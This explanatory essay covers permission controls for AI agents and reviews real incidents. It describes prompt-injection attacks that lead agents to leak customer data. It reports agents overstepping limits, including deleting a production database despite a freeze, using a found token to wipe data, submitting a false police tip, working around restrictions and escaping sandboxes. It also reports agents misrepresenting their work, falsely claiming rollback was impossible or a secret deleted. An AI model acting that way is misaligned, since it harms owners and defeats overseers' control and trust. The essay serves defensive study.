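Suppose a coding agent has to fix a program that won't build. Read access costs 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together cost 12. The agent reads for six minutes, which costs 9 units. It then requests write access too, and the price for both is now 14 units a minute because it made a request recently. It finishes six minutes later and gives both permissions back, having spent another 84 units. The total is 93 units, and the agent had write access for six minutes. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units.

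A separate program issues the credentials and enforces the budget, so the limits hold even if the model ignores how much of the budget its access uses. With a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 a minute, an agent can use at most 900 units in an hour unless the owner grants more. The budget caps how much access the agent can have and for how long, but a leak takes only seconds. The three researchers therefore recommend requiring approval for every use of a permission that allows irreversible actions, or withholding that permission entirely. They acknowledge that a hijacked agent could waste the budget and delay legitimate work. They also say their numbers are illustrations, not results.

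Cost labels on tools are useful only if agents respond to them. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this separately by adding a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 8/10", without enforcing anything. Premature use of powerful tools fell wherever it had been common. It dropped from 38.4% to 19.1% in Qwen3.5-397B, and by more than two-thirds in DeepSeek-v3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Labels of the same length about response times had no such effect. But on most models the cost labels mainly delayed the problem. The agent tried each ordinary tool once, got three temporary errors and then used a powerful tool, although a second attempt at any ordinary one would have worked.

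The table shows the share of scenarios that five of the models completed without a powerful tool.

| Model | No addition | Cost labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

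Claude's figures are low because it usually stopped after the errors and reported them, which is safe but leaves the task undone. Adding labels to a written instruction helped considerably for three of the five models, but the instruction worked better alone for the other two. The experiment didn't test an enforced budget, which is the larger part of the proposal.

### What the limits cost

Users are likely to notice wrongly refused actions more than any other drawback of permission limits, but research measures these refusals only indirectly. Most tests report how many tasks an agent completed. That figure doesn't separate failures caused by refusals from the agent's ordinary failures, and it doesn't show when an agent was refused an action but finished the task by a longer route.

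The comparisons still show that agents complete fewer tasks under cruder limits. An older defence removes whole tools before the agent starts. In Shi and colleagues' tests, agents completed fewer tasks with it than with Progent, because it couldn't allow a tool for some arguments and not for others. Progent did better when it could revise its initial rules than when they stayed fixed. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, models that selected scopes sometimes granted too few permissions for the agent to finish, especially when the plan had several steps.

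Policies also have to be written and maintained. MiniScope needs an accurate list of the operations behind every tool, and that list goes out of date when a service changes. Zhou and Zhang warn that a tool can begin forwarding data to another company while its name and arguments stay the same. A rule written for the old version would still allow it. Peters-Gill and colleagues left CaMeL's data policies out of their experiments partly because they would have had to choose arbitrarily among many possibilities, but a shop that wants such policies has to make that choice.

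A check can only enforce the policy it is given, and people often make that policy too broad, as many Claude Code users do with their allow rules. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a programmer who connects an agent to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with an older type of access key. The key lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, on every project the programmer can reach. Summarising one project's open issues takes only two read-only tools. A narrower key would be safer, but the programmer might next want the agent to fix the code, and then to work on a different project. The habit of granting too much access is older than AI agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a 2022 study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

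Companies that sell agents also request excess permissions. Zhu and colleagues found six cases when they examined the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested as users connected other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested permissions covering 50 operations when its advertised functions needed 32. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete mail, although the product described the connection as read-only. Claude's Google Drive connection had an optional permission to change and delete files that went beyond its stated purpose. The companies may have corrected these problems since 2025, but users could hardly have noticed them on a consent screen.

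### Gaps that remain

Zhou and Zhang's survey identifies several problems that existing systems only partly solve. One is that a limit can be lost when one program passes a permission to another. Suppose a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential for sending mail that doesn't specify the message or the recipient. Even though each program works as designed, the mail service would accept the credential as valid and deliver anything to anyone.

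A plan may also be needlessly intrusive even if the agent gets only the permissions that plan requires. An agent asked for a report could process a few approved records on its own machine, or fetch a much larger set and send it to an outside analysis service. A solver like MiniScope's would find the fewest permissions needed for whichever plan it received. Zhou and Zhang want agents to compare plans first, and to ask for more access only if no adequate plan fits the permissions they already have.

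Limits that several agents share are hard to enforce because each agent may check only its own limit. If the shop's agent gives two helpers permission to pay one refund each for the same teapot, both can stay within their limits and the customer gets $76 instead of $38. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the refund for one helper before either pays. It also has to check and reserve in a single step, so that both helpers can't pass the check at the same moment.

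Retrying a payment request that timed out creates the same danger, since the first attempt may have gone through. Payment systems can recognise a repeated request by its identifier, but the identifier won't match if the agent responds to the timeout by rewording the request, splitting it in two or using another tool.

Withdrawing an agent's permission may not stop an action it has already requested. If the manager revokes the agent's access after the timeout, the agent can't try again, but the payment company may still pay the refund if it has already received the request. Until the company confirms whether it paid the refund, the shop has to treat the $38 as possibly spent.

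## How separately harmless permissions combine

Suppose the kitchenware shop takes away its agent's refund tool, so the agent can only read the support inbox, look up orders and send replies. A reviewer considers these permissions one at a time and approves all three. Reading an email changes nothing. Support staff look up orders all day, and the records stay inside the shop. A reply is usually a few sentences about a parcel.

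Suppose a reviewer has approved an agent to read a customer inbox, look up orders and send replies. A stranger sends a question about delivery times, with a hidden instruction to look up the last fifty orders and put the customers' names and addresses in the reply. If the model obeys, the stranger gets this data even though the reviewer approved every kind of tool call the model made. The theft needs all three permissions, because the model receives the instruction through the inbox, gets the data with the order tool and sends it out in the reply.

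*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives an example in which the violation is harder to spot. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but sending the file would break the user's rule because the agent put the raw rows in it several steps earlier.

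In the paper's experiment on approval displays, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about proposed actions, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary approval prompt, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. A display that showed the combined effect of the earlier steps and the next one reduced this to 24.2%, but it also slightly reduced approval of harmless actions, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

### Meta's Rule of Two

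A simpler approach is to avoid giving an agent the whole dangerous combination. In June 2025, Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak the data to whoever wrote the content. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

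- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable way to check them.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant much like the shop's agent, and offers three ways to make it comply. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders. This might suit a personal inbox, but the shop's customers are strangers. It could work without private data, but then the shop's agent could explain the returns policy and couldn't find anyone's parcel. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Because the shop has to write to strangers, a clerk would need to read every reply.

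A better option for the shop would be a small program outside the model that lets the agent open only the orders placed from the sender's email address, and reply only to that address. The agent would still have all three properties, so under the rule it would fall in the same category as the one that gave away fifty addresses. But the only private data it could leak would belong to the person receiving it. Forging a customer's address wouldn't help a thief, because the reply would go to the real customer.

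The count can also be too lenient. Suppose one session reads a stranger's email and writes a support ticket, and a second session reads the ticket, opens customer records and sends replies. Each session appears to have only two of the properties. But the ticket can carry the stranger's instructions into the second session, so the shop has to treat the ticket as untrustworthy too. Meta allows an agent to change its combination of properties partway through a session if an attack can't then be completed. For instance, it could browse the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

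Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that people may approve a warning without reading it. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's addition of "changing state", because his own trifecta covered only data theft. He thought the rule was the best practical advice at the time, since published defences against prompt injection kept failing under determined attack. Models have since become much harder to trick, but an attacker can try many times because emails cost almost nothing to send. Trajectory Labs found that attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average without permission checks. If every attempt independently had that chance, someone who sent the shop 1,000 emails would have about a 59% chance of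 succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a low success rate doesn't make the combination safe.

### Judging the path as well as the next action

The Rule of Two restricts a whole session in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) instead proposes deciding, before each action, whether to allow it based on what the agent has already done. In the paper's example, reading a database is harmless by itself, but reading it and then sending an external email could leak data, and inspecting either step alone wouldn't reveal the leak.

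They write a policy as a function:

π<sub>j</sub>(*A*, *P<sub>i</sub>*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here *j* identifies the policy, and *A* is the agent, including the organisation's records about it. *P<sub>i</sub>* is the path, meaning the *i* steps the agent has completed, with their inputs and outputs. *s*\* is the proposed next action. Σ holds facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which kinds of data each has opened. The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy.

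Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores the path. It checks whether this agent may take this type of action, and returns 0 if so and 1 if not. It would treat a reply the same way whether the agent had opened one order or fifty. A written instruction isn't a policy in this sense, because it doesn't block any actions.

One of Kaptein and colleagues' example policies scores each external message by taking the sensitivity rating of the most sensitive data the agent has opened so far and dividing it by the highest possible rating. Suppose the shop rates the contents of an order 2 out of 5 and a home address 4 out of 5. A reply would score 0.4 if the agent had seen only the contents, and 0.8 once it had seen an address. Software can apply this policy without rereading the agent's history, because it only has to store the highest rating so far.

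When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into one:

*v<sub>i</sub>* = 1 − ∏<sub>j</sub> (1 − π<sub>j</sub>)

If the data policy returns 0.8 and a policy against overly long tasks returns 0.1, the combined score is 1 − (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.82. The organisation decides at which scores the action proceeds, pauses for human review or is blocked.

The formula gives a true probability only if the policies' violations are independent. If two policies detect the same problem and each return 0.4, the formula counts the problem twice and produces 0.64. Ten policies that each return 0.05 would produce 0.40. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that small scores can add up to block an action that no single policy would block.

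The individual scores aren't probabilities yet either. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, a company whose product applies these ideas and treats its scores as severity ratings. Turning them into probabilities would require many recorded paths on which people had marked the violations. The paper makes a good case for looking at the path, but it reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how well this scoring works.

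The evidence for yes-or-no rules is better. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a program that records which earlier events may have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks external messages that depend on both untrusted input and sensitive data, even indirectly, such as through a file that the agent wrote earlier. In effect, this applies the Rule of Two to one action instead of a whole session. On the AgentDojo tasks, FORGE was about as secure as existing data-flow tracking, and agents completed substantially more of their work.

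But the same rule would also block almost every proper reply from the shop, because those replies depend on both a stranger's email and a customer's order. The shop would need a narrower rule that blocks a reply only if it depends on a record belonging to someone other than the recipient. FORGE's rule language could probably express this, but the order system would have to supply the owner of each record.

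Checks on an agent's history have also worked in other tests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, software that tracked where files came from detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it was allowed to block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on an open model exceeded the user's consent by combining permitted actions in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that tracked the combination stopped all the violations, while one that checked only whether the actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference.

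### What a single path can't show

Pandey and colleagues also prove that some violations are invisible to any monitor that checks one run at a time. In their example, a user asks an assistant to schedule a meeting and lets it share when they are free but not why they are busy.

In two hypothetical runs, the user is free at the same times. In one, the user's Tuesday appointment is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers Monday. In the other, the appointment is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers Wednesday. Neither offer breaks a rule by itself, because the user is free on both days. But if the interview caused the change, the offer reveals something about why the user is busy on Tuesday, which the user wanted to keep private.

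The rule requires two runs with the same authorised information to disclose the same things. A single run can't violate it alone, because a violation is a difference between two runs. If a monitor checks runs one at a time, any run it flags complies with the rule on its own. No such monitor, however sophisticated, can catch these violations without raising false alarms.

Comparing runs avoids the problem, but none of the six guardrails Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares them. A comparison also provides only statistical evidence, because a model can answer the same request differently by chance. For the calendar, giving the assistant a tool that returns only free and busy times would be much simpler.

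### Least autonomy

Permissions can also combine across several agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents that are safe individually may still form an unsafe system. Many reasonable actions can together lead to harm that no single step caused. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the agents together in the arrangement the organisation will use.

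Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to look for dangerous arrangements before anyone runs the agents. Least privilege concerns what one agent can access. Least autonomy also counts what the agent might bring about through other agents. (Parisel's "autonomy" is therefore closer to what *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls agency.)

The theory starts by placing an organisation's resources in a tree. The whole organisation is at depth 0, its main divisions are at depth 1, and individual files, accounts and queues are further down. For any two different resources, one finds their lowest common ancestor, the smallest unit of the organisation that contains both. If that ancestor has depth *D*, the distance between the resources is

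2<sup>−(2*D*+1)</sup>

Two resources in different main divisions share only the whole organisation, so *D* = 0 and the distance is 2<sup>−1</sup> = 0.5. If they share a main division but no smaller unit, *D* = 1 and the distance is 2<sup>−3</sup> = 0.125. Each further level they share divides the distance by four.

Parisel then multiplies the distance by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, using the higher of the two resources' factors. The factor reflects how much a resource matters for confidentiality and integrity, and whether it controls access to something else.

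| Depth of lowest common ancestor | Distance with factor 1 | Distance with factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.03125 | 0.0625 |

The factor can at most double a distance, so two highly sensitive resources in one division still count as closer than two ordinary ones in different divisions.

Two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can message each other directly. A shared resource that both can only read doesn't count. When agents meet through a resource, Parisel measures the writing agent's potential influence on the reading agent by the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. For agents that can message each other, the measure covers all the actions of both. Parisel keeps a link between the agents if this number reaches a threshold, θ, chosen by the organisation.

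Suppose the shop has grown and now has two main divisions, Customer Service and Finance. Its support agent can write only to a ticket queue in Customer Service. A delivery agent reads that queue and the courier schedule, which is also in Customer Service. A finance agent reads the queue and the shop's bank records, which are in Finance, and approves refunds that the support agent then issues.

The support agent is linked to both of the other agents through the queue. Its potential influence on the delivery agent depends on the distance between the queue and the courier schedule, which is 0.125, or 0.25 with the highest sensitivity factor. Its potential influence on the finance agent depends on the distance between the queue and the bank records, which is 0.5, or 1 with the highest factor. A threshold of 0.3 therefore removes the link to the delivery agent and keeps the link to the finance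 agent, whatever the sensitivity factors are.

The support agent's "effective autonomy" is its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach along the kept links. It now includes reading the bank records, even though the support agent's login can't open them. This is a worst case. In practice, the support agent may be able to influence only whether the finance agent approves a refund.

A system must meet three conditions to satisfy least autonomy. No agent's effective autonomy may include two actions whose resources are further apart than a second limit, τ. The organisation must have explicitly authorised every kept link. And the links must not create what Parisel calls collusion, which need not be intentional. Collusion occurs when an agent can influence the agent that approves its access, or when the approver can influence the agent that receives access. Links can also connect parts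 of the organisation that it wants to keep separate.

The shop's arrangement fails the last condition. A customer's email could lead the support agent to write a convincing but false ticket, and the finance agent could then approve a refund based on it. Neither agent would have exceeded its permissions. Authorising the link wouldn't fix this, because the theory has no exception for authorised collusion.

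### How far the theory can be trusted

The shop could satisfy the condition by transferring approvals to an agent that reads only the ticket queue. The potential influence would fall below 0.3 and the link would disappear. A deceived approver could then expose less, but a false ticket could fool the new approver just as easily, so a missing link isn't evidence of safety. Parisel is clear that a link represents possible exposure and isn't evidence that any data or instructions have passed along it.

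The formula has a more serious gap when agents share a resource, because it counts only what the second agent can read. If the finance agent could pay money out of an account but not read it, that power would add nothing to the support agent's potential influence. The limit τ covers everything an agent can do, so it might still flag the finance agent, but the formula could miss the dangerous link between the two agents.

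The results also depend heavily on the shape of the tree. In the shop, any threshold above 0.25 and up to 0.5 would give the same answer as 0.3. But if the owners put Customer Service and Finance under a new unit called Operations, the common ancestor of the queue and the bank records would move from depth 0 to depth 1. Their distance would fall from 0.5 to 0.125, and the link would disappear even though what the agents could do hadn't changed. Parisel treats the threshold as a policy choice that an organisation should document and justify. The shape of the tree and the sensitivity factors need the same scrutiny.

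The theory also leaves out the order of events, so an approval that expires after a minute counts the same as a permanent one. Reading a file and deleting it are at distance zero from each other because both actions concern the same resource. The sensitivity factors cover confidentiality and integrity but not financial loss, which would be the shop's main worry.

Parisel demonstrates the method on an invented company with ten agents. The threshold is 0.21875, the distance between Finance and Engineering resources (0.125) multiplied by a sensitivity factor of 1.75. The method keeps four links and finds two pairs of agents with a collusion problem, though all four agents in those pairs are within their individual limits. Reviewing one agent at a time would have missed both pairs, so the example shows what the theory adds to least privilege. But Parisel built the company to contain these problems.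 Nobody has yet shown whether the arrangements the method flags in real organisations lead to more harm than the ones it passes, or how many harmless arrangements it would flag.

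## Incidents in which permissions shaped the damage

Parisel's company and the kitchenware shop are invented, but agents have also caused damage in real organisations. In some incidents, the agent had a permission that its task didn't need. In others, people stated a limit but nothing enforced it. In still others, the agent did harm with a permission it had a good reason to hold.

### Replit's code freeze

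In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that Lemkin spent nine days directing the agent as it built a front end, the part of an app that users see, for a database of business contacts. He then told the agent to "freeze" the code, and later found that it had erased the database.

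SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". On the five-role scale, Lemkin meant to be an approver. But the freeze and the instruction were only text in the agent's prompt, much like the shop's $50 rule. The agent could still run commands on the production database, which held the app's real data.

Lemkin was away when the agent deleted the data, and he doesn't seem to have had a setting that would have enforced the freeze. Replit was in a better position to prevent the deletion. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and offered Lemkin a refund. According to Fortune (2025), Replit started automatically separating development and production databases, improved its system for restoring earlier versions, and began developing a "planning-only" mode for discussing changes without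 risk to the live app.

Separating the databases would have changed the outcome. If the agent's login works only on a development copy, an agent that ignores a freeze can damage only that copy. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying this would prevent such a deletion "categorically". That is fair for a direct deletion, but changes eventually have to reach the live app, and a faulty update to the database's structure could still destroy real data when someone applies it. A planning-only mode could also have enforced the freeze if Lemkin had switched it on.

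The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But in a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked, so the damage was much smaller than it first looked. When Lemkin asked why it had deleted the data, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". That explanation deserves little trust, since the agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

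### PocketOS's access token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes.

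The agent found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It needed an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The volume held the production database and its backups. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, wrote that the agent deleted all of them in nine seconds with a single request to Railway.

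PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company hadn't realised the token allowed this. Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit, instead attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an AI agent access to the production system. The difference is small in practice, because a working token in a file that an agent can read gives the agent access, whether or not anyone intended it. A company that wants to know what its agent can do therefore has to count every credential the agent could find, including those it wasn't meant to use.

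Nobody could realistically have intervened during those nine seconds. But PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't access it, and Railway could have required confirmation before deleting a volume. A permission prompt in Cursor might also have helped, although the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

A token that worked only for domains would have been the most dependable limit, because Railway would have refused the deletion no matter how the agent got the token or what it was trying to fix. Hiding the token would also have blocked this attempt, but the agent was already looking for a way around an obstacle and might have found another credential. One of Anthropic's agents similarly began searching for other access keys after it hit a login error. But if Railway offered no narrower token, PocketOS couldn't have restricted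 the token this way by itself.

PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, which left its customers without recent reservations. Railway later restored the missing data from off-site backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Those backups survived because the token gave no access to them, while the backups on the volume were deleted along with the data.

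Some details of the incident come from the agent itself, and The Verge advises caution about them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. So the PocketOS case, like Replit's, involved stated limits that no software enforced, and both agents had more access than they needed. The cases differ in how much the owners knew. Lemkin knew what the agent mustn't do and needed software to enforce it, while PocketOS had to discover that the token was dangerous before it could restrict it.

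### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

The Associated Press reported, in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide that included a tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

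Anthropic's instructions barred the model from buying anything, opening or logging in to accounts, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model could therefore send the tip without getting around any of its restrictions.

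There was also a good reason to allow forms. Searching a library catalogue or looking up a train often means submitting one, so an agent that practises tasks on the web couldn't do much without them. Permission to submit forms on random live websites was arguably too broad, and this case differs from PocketOS's partly in degree. But this permission is much harder to narrow. Managing domains never requires deleting a database, so a token for that job can exclude deletion, whereas a catalogue search and a false police tip both involve typing text into a box and pressing a button. The kitchenware shop's reply tool is hard to restrict for the same reason, because the agent needs it to help customers but can also use it to tell one of them, falsely, that a lost parcel will arrive tomorrow.

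Nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip until 28 September, 72 days later. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay unacceptable. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. A check on the recipient's side, which Anthropic did not control, therefore prevented further harm.

Running the test on saved copies of web pages would have prevented the false tip, but it would have made the test somewhat less realistic. Anthropic has gone further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". This limit is crude because it also stops harmless tests that need the live web, but it doesn't require the model, or the person writing its instructions, to anticipate which forms could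 do harm.

Turning off the internet for evaluations also leaves a gap, because some of the actions happened during ordinary work at the company. In one, a researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project, and the model got data from a state agency without paying the agency's fee. Anthropic is moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment. It has also built tools that blocked all of the reported actions in its tests. Such tools should at least be able to do that, but the result doesn't show how they would handle a new kind of action.

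In another incident in Anthropic's report, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. This seems to be another instruction that nothing enforced. In other incidents, models got around restrictions, including limits in the tool Anthropic had given them for fetching web pages. Anthropic describes most of the actions as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. This doesn't describe the false tip, where no restriction stood in the way. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, better training against persistence would do little to prevent a similar tip.

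### Isolation that nobody had checked

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident, and California is suing OpenAI over it. The isolation should have made the break-in impossible, and its failure shows that a limit reduces risk only if software enforces it and somebody checks that it works.

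Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a simpler failure of the same kind. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the open internet.

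In these cases, as in Replit's, people relied on a limit that wasn't in force. The problem was probably harder to notice here. Anyone who thought about Lemkin's freeze could see that it was only a message to a model, but a test environment has real software around it, and the people running the test may have no reason to doubt that the software works. The obvious precaution is to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the agent starts, and to cancel the test if the connection succeeds. Someone would have to repeat this check after every configuration change.

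Such faults don't seem to be rare. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic later reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a compromise of any system outside the sandbox, and Anthropic found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox's boundary to reach outside resources. The company has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

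### Why the incidents give no rate

These incidents show how permissions can fail, but not how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many similar incidents stayed private. Lemkin and Crane chose to describe their losses on social media, but a company that loses a database and restores it may tell no one.

Victims may not know that anything has happened. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations in the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed had detected the intrusions before the company contacted them. Anthropic found those three only because it reviewed its own tests in response to OpenAI's incident, according to PBS. Bot Mutiny summarises a report that, until the Wall Street Journal asked, Google didn't disclose how its Gemini model had got into three companies' websites during a test in May.

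The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 test transcripts and missed a fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful risk for agents in use, since many of the agents in those transcripts had no opportunity to harm anyone outside. The count also depends on what is considered severe, and it doesn't include the false police tip.

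Incident records can also be wrong about the damage. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back. The monitor labels its summary as AI-generated. Adding up losses from such entries would overstate the damage from this incident.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one set of tests in which the number of attempts is known, so a rate can be calculated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access,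 as it routinely did then but no longer does. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and it ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The 21% is therefore very little guide to how often an agent that answers customers' emails would exceed its scope.

Digital Trends reports a wider count by the institute, which found 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. An agent can take several unauthorised actions in one run, so fewer than 19 runs may have been affected.

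Public incidents are even less useful for judging how often limits work. If Railway had blocked the deletion, PocketOS would have had an error message in a log, and Crane would have had nothing to post about. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious incidents in depth. To measure what permissions prevent, companies would also have to record the harmful actions their software blocked and how many tasks their agents completed without attempting any.

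## Governed and ungoverned deployments compared

Comparing similar agents doing similar work, with and without governance, would give better evidence of how often limits work. Here, a deployment is governed if software outside the model limits what the agent can do and logs its actions, and a named person can stop it. An ungoverned deployment relies on the model's own behaviour and on written instructions.

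### A checklist

The definition is easier to apply as five questions that someone can answer by testing the system. The kitchenware shop's original setup does badly on them.

| | Test | The shop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Does the payment record name the agent? | No, it names the manager. |
| Enforced permissions | If the agent requests a $5,000 refund, does any software refuse? | No, the $50 rule is only in the instructions. |
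| Logs | Can someone trace a refund back to the email behind it without asking the agent? | Only partly, because the payment system records the payment but not the reason. |
| A way to stop it | Can staff cut off the agent without locking out anyone else? | No, they would have to change the manager's password. |
| A named person | Does one person answer for the agent, with the authority to change its permissions? | No, the records point to the manager, but the owners chose the permissions. |

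The agent first needs a separate identity because the payment system can't give it narrower permissions than the manager while both use the same login. For delegated work, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that software record the whole chain of delegation and allow an agent to do only what everyone in the chain may do. Suppose the manager can issue refunds, send replies and export the customer list, and the support agent can issue refunds and send replies. If the support agent passes work to a helper that has tools for replies and exports, the helper can only send replies.

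An operator can stop an agent without shutting it down. Tallam lists six alternatives to allowing or denying an action: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it, or roll it back. The shop could hold all refunds for an afternoon while the agent kept answering questions about parcels. Tallam has tested the core of this design, but not with a live agent, so the design is more useful as a list of features to ask for than as evidence that the parts work together.

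### Between the extremes

Most real deployments probably meet only some of these conditions, because different organisations are responsible for them. An agent's developer may provide a sandbox and a log, but the payment company decides whether a narrow credential exists, and only the employer can name a responsible person. A control may also cover one tool and not another, or be documented but switched off by a configuration error. Anthropic's estimate that 80% of its customers' agent actions came from agents with at least one safeguard could be correct even if very few of those agents had all five.

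In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied a deployment of this mixed kind. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, the open-source software also used by the agent that deleted Summer Yue's inbox. Each agent had an owner with administrative control and ran on its own virtual machine, not on anyone's personal computer. Inside that machine, the agent had almost no limits and could run any command, use any tool and rewrite its own instruction files. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

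The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, unless a request looked openly harmful. One agent gave an outsider a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. Another disclosed its fictional owner's Social Security and bank account numbers. In a separate incident, the agent that gave away the emails wiped its own email set-up to protect an outsider's secret. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. That false report is a good reason to take logs from the surrounding software rather than from the agent.

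Two agents kept up a conversation with each other for at least nine days. Their owner could have ended it at any time, but a way to stop an agent does little good if nobody is watching. The conversation used only about 60,000 tokens (the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure usage). But agents also responded to brief requests by starting background programs with no end condition, then reported success and moved on, leaving permanent changes on their owners' machines.

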